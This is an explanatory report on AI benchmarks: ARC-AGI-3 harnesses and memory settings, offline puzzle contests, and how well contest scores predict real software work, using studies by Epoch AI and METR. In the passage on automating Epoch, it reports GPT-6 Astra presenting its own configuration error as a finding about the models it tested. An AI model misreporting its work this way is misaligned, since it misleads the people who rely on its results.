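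The choice of human reference is more controversial. *momom2's shortform* compares the method to p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result), objecting that the human reference includes only people who succeeded, which guarantees a high human score. OpenAI estimated from the published game logs that the average tester scored about 48% on the public games, which gives the objection some support. A score of 100% therefore represents a typical successful player rather than the average tester. This doesn't affect comparisons between models, but it changes what "human level" means.

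### Why thinking is free

ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions that reach the game. A model can reason for an hour, run a program or reject ten ideas before it acts, and none of this lowers its score. ARC Prize wanted to measure how much experience of a game a player needs, and actions can be counted in the same way for people and machines. The official leaderboard shows the cost of each run next to its score, so heavy computation is at least visible.

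Some developers have taken full advantage of the scoring, which counts an agent's actions but not its thinking. *Retrodict* is an agent that has to check each guess about a game's rules against everything it has seen so far before it can take another action. *Baseline1* writes a Python program that imitates the game and then plans inside the imitation, where mistakes don't affect the score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists these two at 99.9% and 99.0% on the public games in July 2026, for $654 and $400. These scores are self-reported, and the developers could study the games beforehand. ARC Prize also published a harness that scores 100% on the public set just by replaying recorded human moves.

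### OpenAI's July experiment

At launch, the four best models on the semi-private games were Claude Opus 4.6 (0.5%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.4%), GPT-5.4 (0.2%) and Grok 4.20 (0.1%). If all games had six levels, a model could score 0.5% by matching people on the tutorial levels of six games and completing nothing else. In early July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, compared with 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that much of this failure came from the harness. The model was forgetting what it had worked out:

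1. On each turn, the model receives the current grid, reasons about it privately, and replies with an action and perhaps a short note.
2. The official harness then discarded the private reasoning. On the next turn the model could see its earlier moves and notes but not the thinking behind them, so it had to interpret the game again almost from scratch. With *retained reasoning*, the earlier thinking stays in the conversation.
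3. When the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the official harness deleted the oldest messages. One grid has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 grids fit, and the model could lose its first discoveries about a game while it was still playing. With *compaction*, a summary replaces the old messages.

OpenAI uses both features in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent, and trains its models to work with them. The features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. They also cut its output to about a sixth, because the model no longer had to work out the rules again on every turn.

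The model and the games were the same in both conditions, so the fact that OpenAI was testing its own model on games that anyone can study does little to explain the gap. The published scores show only the combined effect of the two settings, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

The result is stronger evidence about the harness than about how rival models compare. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) had reported 30.2% for that model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* covers OpenAI's higher figure of 38.3%, but that score comes from the public games, where GPT-5.6 Sol had also scored higher than on the semi-private ones under the official harness. The two companies' models may not have had equal conditions in the official tests either, despite the common harness. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had reached GPT-5.6 Sol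 through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, on the semi-private games in two ways. The *standard harness* is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The *provider adapter* uses the memory features that the model's own developer designed, which for OpenAI means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and the total cost of each run:

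| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

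This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's July experiment, because an outside organisation ran the tests on games that OpenAI had not published results for and, as far as anyone knows, had not trained on. The adapter improved the score at every level of reasoning effort and cut the cost by at least a third, and sometimes by half or more. Reasoning effort made a large difference with the standard harness but very little with the adapter.

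The bottom row is the most surprising, because the adapter raised the model's score from 35% to 97% with reasoning switched off, when there should have been little private thinking to retain. This suggests that the handling of older messages matters a lot on its own, although ARC Prize didn't test the features separately. Oddly, the model also scored higher with the standard harness when it used no reasoning than when it used low reasoning. Perhaps a model that can't think privately writes more of its thinking into the notes, which the harness keeps.

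Headlines often compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses, and that the site's own first article had made the same comparison. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large gain for two models released about two months apart, so the article's title overstates the harness's role. The harness accounts for the remaining 37 points, but GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3% with similar harness features, and on easier games.

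With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now finds that leading models tend either to misunderstand a level or to finish it about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded. Without the cap, a model that used half as many actions as the human reference would score 400% on a level, so the capped score doesn't measure how far ahead of people such a model is.

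The model's notes help explain its success. It developed a compact notation for recording the positions of objects, the effects of controls and its plan for the next few moves. In one game it wrote "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where "P" gave the player's position and "empty" meant the player was carrying nothing. ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, the harness with a searchable log of past play. Astra could run code there, and it wrote separate programs for navigating the maze, fighting the guards and predicting the patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had neither a computer program nor a notepad.

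### How the ranking changed in December

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that the foundation released on 4 December 2026. The table combines them with the scores in ARC Prize's list. The list doesn't label the harness, but its 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 must come from a different set-up than the standard score of 81.2%, presumably the provider adapter.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
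|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% (1st) | 97.7% (2nd) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% (2nd) | 100% (1st) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% (3rd) | 97.5% (3rd) |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points with the standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads by two with the adapters. Gemini 4 Argon gains the most from its adapter, 48 points, and ends up almost level with Claude.

The small differences in the right-hand column mean little. With 55 games, each game is worth 1.8 points, so Claude and Gemini each fell short by about 1.3 games' worth of points. GPT-6 Astra's scores with the adapter varied by three points across effort levels in no clear order, which suggests that gaps this size can arise by chance. The benchmark with adapters is saturated for these three models, but it still separates weaker models. ARC Prize's list has Grok 4.7 at 10.1% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8% in its October version.

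The standard harness separates the top models well, but the reason for the gaps is less clear. A model may score lower because it reasons worse about games, or because its developer trained it to rely on memory features that the harness lacks. Gemini's results suggest the second explanation, since it solved nearly everything with its own features.

### A common harness or the provider's own

ARC Prize's main argument for the standard harness is that it makes results comparable, since every model receives the same information in the same form and must choose what to write down. ARC Prize also thinks a truly general AI should be able to solve the games with this harness, without special help.

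It has good reason to be wary of custom harnesses. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one while looking at only three of the public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but on yet another the model scored 0% with or without it. Engineers can put part of the solution into a harness, and that part may not work on other games. The Pokémon runs had the same problem.

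OpenAI argues that every test involves choices about settings, so testers should choose the settings that customers use. A score from a set-up that deletes the model's reasoning after every move is a poor guide to how well the model works in Codex. Retained reasoning and compaction also contain no hints about puzzle games, so the Duke result is weak evidence against them.

Chollet took a similar view of such features. Noqta, a technology blog, quotes him as ruling out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepting "general-purpose API settings available to all API users" if testers report the settings and the cost. (An API is the interface through which other software uses a model.) ARC Prize now publishes labeled results from both harnesses.

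The adapter score is better for comparing models with people, because the human testers could remember their reasoning between moves, and a model that keeps its reasoning plays under conditions closer to theirs. It is also more relevant to choosing a model to buy. The standard harness is useful for the narrower purpose of measuring how well models play when they can rely only on notes they write themselves. Its scores shouldn't be read as a measure of "pure" reasoning ability, because the missing memory affects some models much more than others.

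### The offline contest on the same benchmark

In the Kaggle contest on ARC-AGI-3, entrants submit complete systems that run on the fully private games without network access and within strict computing limits. Winners must publish their code. These rules exclude the leading commercial models.

An earlier trial contest in the summer of 2025 used just three hidden games. Tufa Labs won with 12.58%, using a small neural network that learned which actions were likely to change the picture. It explored more efficiently than random play but still found solutions largely by chance. Tufa Labs also won the 2026 contest, with 72.56%, according to Faisal. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* had offered $700,000 for the first eligible agent to score 100%, which nobody claimed.

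Tufa Labs' system scored slightly higher than the 70.3% that GPT-6.2 Astra achieved with the standard harness, but the results are hard to compare because the two systems played different games and their developers had different aims. Contest entrants can design everything, including the training data, around this one type of game. ARC Prize excludes such systems from its main comparison of commercial models because their scores reflect the designers' preparation as well as the system's own ability to adapt. However, the contest protects much better against leaks and controls the amount of computing.

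The ARC-AGI-2 contest shows how well specialised systems can do. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% (EconoTimes, *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026), up from a winning score of 24% a year earlier. Four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. An offline system can now come within five points of the best commercial model on these puzzles, though few people would expect it to write software or answer medical questions.

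### What near-perfect scores say about learning

GPT-6 Astra and its successors can learn a new game of this kind from very little experience. They work out the controls, the rules and the goal without instructions, and typically need fewer actions than people who succeed at the same game. Until 2026 there was little evidence that language models could do this, and models older than GPT-6 had done poorly on Earthborne Rangers and on AI GameStore's newly made games. The ARC-AGI-3 results are strong evidence that unfamiliarity alone does not put a game beyond the best current systems.

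They are much weaker evidence about longer learning. Human attempts at these games lasted about seven minutes, and successful ones about eight. Togelius and his colleagues were thinking of games that take a skilled person tens of hours to learn. In Earthborne Rangers, a player has to discover over many playthroughs that certain decks of cards work better, even though luck affects every result. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so one observation can settle a question about the rules. ARC Prize stresses that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, and says that Astra's result does not amount to artificial general intelligence.

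It's also uncertain how new the games were to the models. Companies could have trained the models on large numbers of similar games, as ARC Prize suspects happened with the first two versions. ARC Prize can exclude a custom harness from its tests, but it can't inspect a company's training data. The semi-private games have also passed through several companies' systems since March, so they count as leaked under the strict rule that Sculley and colleagues propose. There is no sign that any company trained on them. High scores are also possible without a leak, since Tufa Labs scored 72.56% on games that never left ARC Prize's control. But ARC Prize has no equally secure way to confirm the scores of the commercial models.

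Finally, the score does not measure financial cost. Astra needed less experience of the games than a person, but its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will focus on tasks that require inventing new ideas, which should be harder to saturate but may also be harder to score.

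## How far contest results predict performance at software work

OpenAI's system outscored every human at the 2026 AtCoder algorithm final, but this does not establish that it is a better programmer than any of them, because professional programmers rarely face problems like AtCoder's at work. Models that do well on one kind of benchmark tend to do well on others, including software benchmarks. It is much less clear that getting better at contests makes a model better at software work, and the strongest models of late 2026 still fall short of human standards on some real tasks.

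### A contest problem and a software task

In the Codeforces game about repainting a row of red and blue cells, the problem statement gives all the rules and the longest row a program has to handle. An automatic judge checks the short solution within seconds, and nobody has to read the code afterwards.

A software task usually starts with code that someone else wrote. Suppose a user of Sphinx, a program that turns text files into documentation websites, reports that some links break when a page title contains an apostrophe. The user doesn't know where the fault is or whether other websites depend on the current behaviour. A developer has to find the relevant function among thousands of lines, decide what the program should do, and fix the fault without breaking anything else. The project's *maintainers*, who decide which changes to accept, then review the new code because they may have to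 work with it for years.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects, has features of both contests and software work. Epoch AI explains that a model receives a description of the issue and the codebase from before the fix, then writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs tests that failed before the original fix and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass.

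| | Contest problem | SWE-bench Verified | Ordinary software work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Complete | Description of an issue | Often incomplete, and may change |
| Existing code | None | A real codebase | Usually a real codebase |
| Judge | Automatic tests | Automatic tests | Tests, colleagues and users |
| Length | One short program | Usually a short patch | From one line to a whole product |
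| Maintenance | None | None | Often years |

### How closely benchmarks agree

The best evidence for a link between contest results and software work comes from comparing many benchmarks at once. Epoch AI computed a rank correlation for every pair of 15 benchmarks, using the models that had scores on both. The correlation is 1 if both benchmarks rank the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so sharing a category made little difference. Because benchmarks agree so well, Epoch AI also combines 41 of them into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

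Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses another method, *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The analysis covered benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and it estimated missing scores from those of similar models. One component accounted for about half of the variation. In that component, SWE-bench Verified had a weight of 0.23, a set of competition mathematics problems 0.28, and BALROG, the games benchmark that includes NetHack, 0.27. If all you know about a model is that it does well at games and competition mathematics, you should expect it to be better than average at fixing software too. Estimating missing scores this way may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are, but it probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

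Such correlations can be high even when a contest score is useless for choosing between current models. Here are six invented models:

| Model | Year | Contest score | Software score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 2024 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 2025 | 40 | 50 |
| D | 2025 | 50 | 40 |
| E | 2026 | 70 | 80 |
| F | 2026 | 80 | 70 |

The rank correlation between contest scores and software performance is 0.83, higher than Epoch AI's median, but in every year the model with the better contest score is worse at software. Epoch AI warns of the same problem in its own figures, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025. The correlations in lmgame-Bench had a similar weakness.

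The correlations also can't show that contest training improves performance elsewhere. Companies typically give a new model more computing power, better general data, and more practice at both contests and software. Both scores would then rise even if the contest practice had no effect on software performance.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it helps with all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

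A second, much smaller component gives weak support to the contingent explanation, since it was only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at operating computers and doing office tasks but weaker at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, hence the "Claudiness" in the title. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, but this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

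A newer comparison shows a similar split. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch AI's index but 164 on the software engineering version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The gap is small, but someone choosing between the two for software work by their mathematics scores would have picked the one that scored lower on software engineering.

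A common component also does not show how good a model is in absolute terms. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) draws a parallel with psychology, where "general intelligence" refers to correlations between abilities and not to the number of abilities someone has. A set of models could have perfectly correlated abilities even if none of them could do a programmer's job.

### Code that passes the tests but fails review

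METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often maintainers would accept code that passes SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five AI models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, had written for 95 of the benchmark's issues. About nine in ten of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

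Maintainers don't always agree with one another or with past decisions. To allow for this, METR also had them review 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and they approved 68%. METR then divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rates were 24 percentage points below the pass rates on automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7, compared with 35 points below before it. METR concludes that maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

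Some of the rejected patches were verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the reported issue. GPT-5 wrote most of the accepted solutions in OpenAI's winning ICPC entry, but it was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality, which the ICPC doesn't score.

The models had an important disadvantage compared with human developers, because each model had a single attempt, while people normally revise their code after a reviewer comments on it. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems and doesn't claim to have found a basic limit on what the models can do. The review was lenient in other respects, because the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally require, and couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks.

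OpenAI points out that automatic tests can also reject a solution that works as well as the developers' own, because developers write the tests to check one particular change. This problem seems to have mattered little in METR's sample, where the maintainers found a valid patch among the rejected ones for only one of the 27 issues they checked.

It's less certain whether the gap was widening. Scores from automatic tests rose 9.6 points a year faster than approval rates, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best available at release.

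Newer models have overtaken the ones in this study. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, lists Anthropic's figure of 95.5% for Claude Fable 5 on SWE-bench Verified in June 2026, which leaves little room to improve on that benchmark. FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, also requires code to meet the standards of a production codebase. According to Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*, Anthropic reported 29.3% for Fable 5 on FrontierCode's hardest section, more than double the 13.4% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, and 5.7% for GPT-5.5. These tasks are also harder than those in SWE-bench Verified, so the 66-point difference between Fable 5's two scores doesn't measure code quality alone. Still, the scores show that in mid-2026 a model could come close to a perfect score on automatic tests and still be unable to do a lot of software work.

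### Trials with developers and data from companies

Even a model whose patches fail review might save a developer time, so METR also studied people at work. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to complete tasks when they used AI tools. Many people had expected a speed-up, because the best models of the time could solve 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified without help.

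That result is now too old to describe current tools, and a second trial, which began in August 2025, did not produce a reliable update. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. They were probably the people who benefited most, so losing them would make AI look less useful than it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken.

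METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the refusals, because everyone in it uses AI. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a program for training a language model run faster. Participants with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result for Opus 4.6 after about 4.4 hours, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence of progress between models on that task. However, the task has a single number to improve, so it resembles an AtCoder heuristic contest more than fixing links in Sphinx. The pilot also can't show how much either model helped compared with no model, because nobody worked without AI.

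The largest body of evidence comes from companies. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. The firms had adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare trends at firms that had just adopted them with trends at firms that had not. Coding productivity rose, but software output did not rise as much. With AI agents, code review became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision.

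NVIDIA's IOI system could submit 50 programs per problem because an automatic judge checked each one. If a human colleague had to review them, sending 50 attempts at the same fix would waste more time than it saved. A high contest score that depends on many submissions is therefore weaker evidence of performance at software work than the same score from a single attempt.

### Why contest results may mean more for people

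Employers recruit successful contestants, which suggests that contest results predict something about people. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR*, interviewed 37 contestants, problem setters, coaches and contest platform staff, and surveyed 207 contestants. One coach said that contest techniques are "almost never directly useful" in industry, and that employers want contestants for their passion, teamwork, rigour and ability to cope with stress.

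This is one person's opinion, and the study was about how AI is changing contests, not how well contestants write software. But it plausibly explains why the same score could mean different things for a person and a model. A student who reaches the ICPC finals has usually practised for years and learned to work in a team of three, and both are useful in a job. A model can reach the same score through training and search without either. Pan and colleagues similarly argue that a high score under narrow rules doesn't imply broad ability. Newer models have far surpassed the 2025 models they discuss, but the argument applies to them as well.

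### The strongest models of late 2026 on real work

By late 2026, OpenAI had earned a perfect score in AtCoder's algorithm final, and its later models are presumably at least as good at such problems. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 had also fully or nearly solved ARC-AGI-3 when using their developers' own memory features.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave these two models and four others tasks that Epoch AI's employees do in their jobs. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led its capabilities index.

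*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch AI would hand a task over to a model only if it met all of them. Both models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones, such as matching Epoch AI's graphic style from examples. The overall score therefore understates their programming ability. The pattern is what one would expect if skill at well-specified problems carries over mainly to other well-specified problems.

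In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A contest judge would have rejected a program that gave no answer, and the model could have corrected it, but here the model had to notice the mistake itself. Models already handle some simpler tasks well, however. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work.

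The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects, with people judging whether a paying client would accept the result. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to that standard when the benchmark came out, and Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Many of the projects involve architecture, video or audio, so these percentages are a poor guide to performance on software work.

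Opinions differ more on software engineering itself. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 professional tasks in 11 fields. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it "bad at software engineering". The newsletter Latent Space counted the earlier GPT-6 Astra among the first "fully capable" AI engineers, after its writers used more than 20 billion tokens trying it out before release. They chose their own tasks and judged the results informally, so their verdict is harder to check. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra came close to the best model at software engineering, which suggests a more moderate conclusion. On this evidence, OpenAI's contest record, the strongest of any company, did not give it a lead in software engineering.

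These judgements will soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

### How contest training can weaken the link

A contest score best predicts performance on other work when nobody has trained specifically for the contest. NVIDIA's reinforcement learning rewarded any program that got full credit, so a program with confusing names and the same code copied in five places received the same reward as a clean one. Contest problems also don't require a model to navigate someone else's code or notice that a request is ambiguous. Such training could greatly raise a contest score without improving those skills.

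Suppose that, among ordinary models, every extra 100 points at the IOI goes with 5 extra percentage points on a software benchmark. NVIDIA's training raised its small model's single-sample IOI score by 161 points, which would predict a gain of about 8 percentage points on the benchmark. If the true gain were zero, the contest score would overstate this model's software ability. The correlation across dozens of models might still barely change, so the problem would be hard to detect from the correlation alone.

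Training can also make a model worse at other tasks, as Sokoban training did for database queries in lmgame-Bench. OpenAI's 2025 IOI entry is easier to interpret in this respect because its models were not trained for the event, though their general training may have included many contest problems.

The most direct test is to measure the same model before and after contest training:

1. Save a copy of the model before the training starts.
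2. Train one copy on contest problems and another, for the same amount of time, on unrelated material.
3. Give all three versions the same harness and the same recent software tasks, which should not resemble contest problems.
4. Run automatic tests on the results, and ask maintainers to review them without knowing which version wrote what.
5. Repeat the training with several random seeds.

The copy that trains on unrelated material is needed because extra training of any kind might help. Most of the NVIDIA model's gain came from imitating another company's model, and those examples could have improved its general reasoning even if they had not been about contests.

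The test also needs enough tasks. With a pass rate of around 60% on 500 tasks, the difference between two versions has a 95% margin of error of about ±6 percentage points if each version gets its own set of tasks. If both attempt the same 500 and the outcome changes on only a fifth of them, the margin falls to about ±4 points. The test could then detect a gain of 8 points, but not one of 2.

Epoch AI suggests another way to test whether abilities are linked, which is to check whether scores on an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark follow the common component. It concedes that outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell what is unusual for it. A before-and-after test largely avoids this problem because whoever runs it knows what the model practised between the two measurements.
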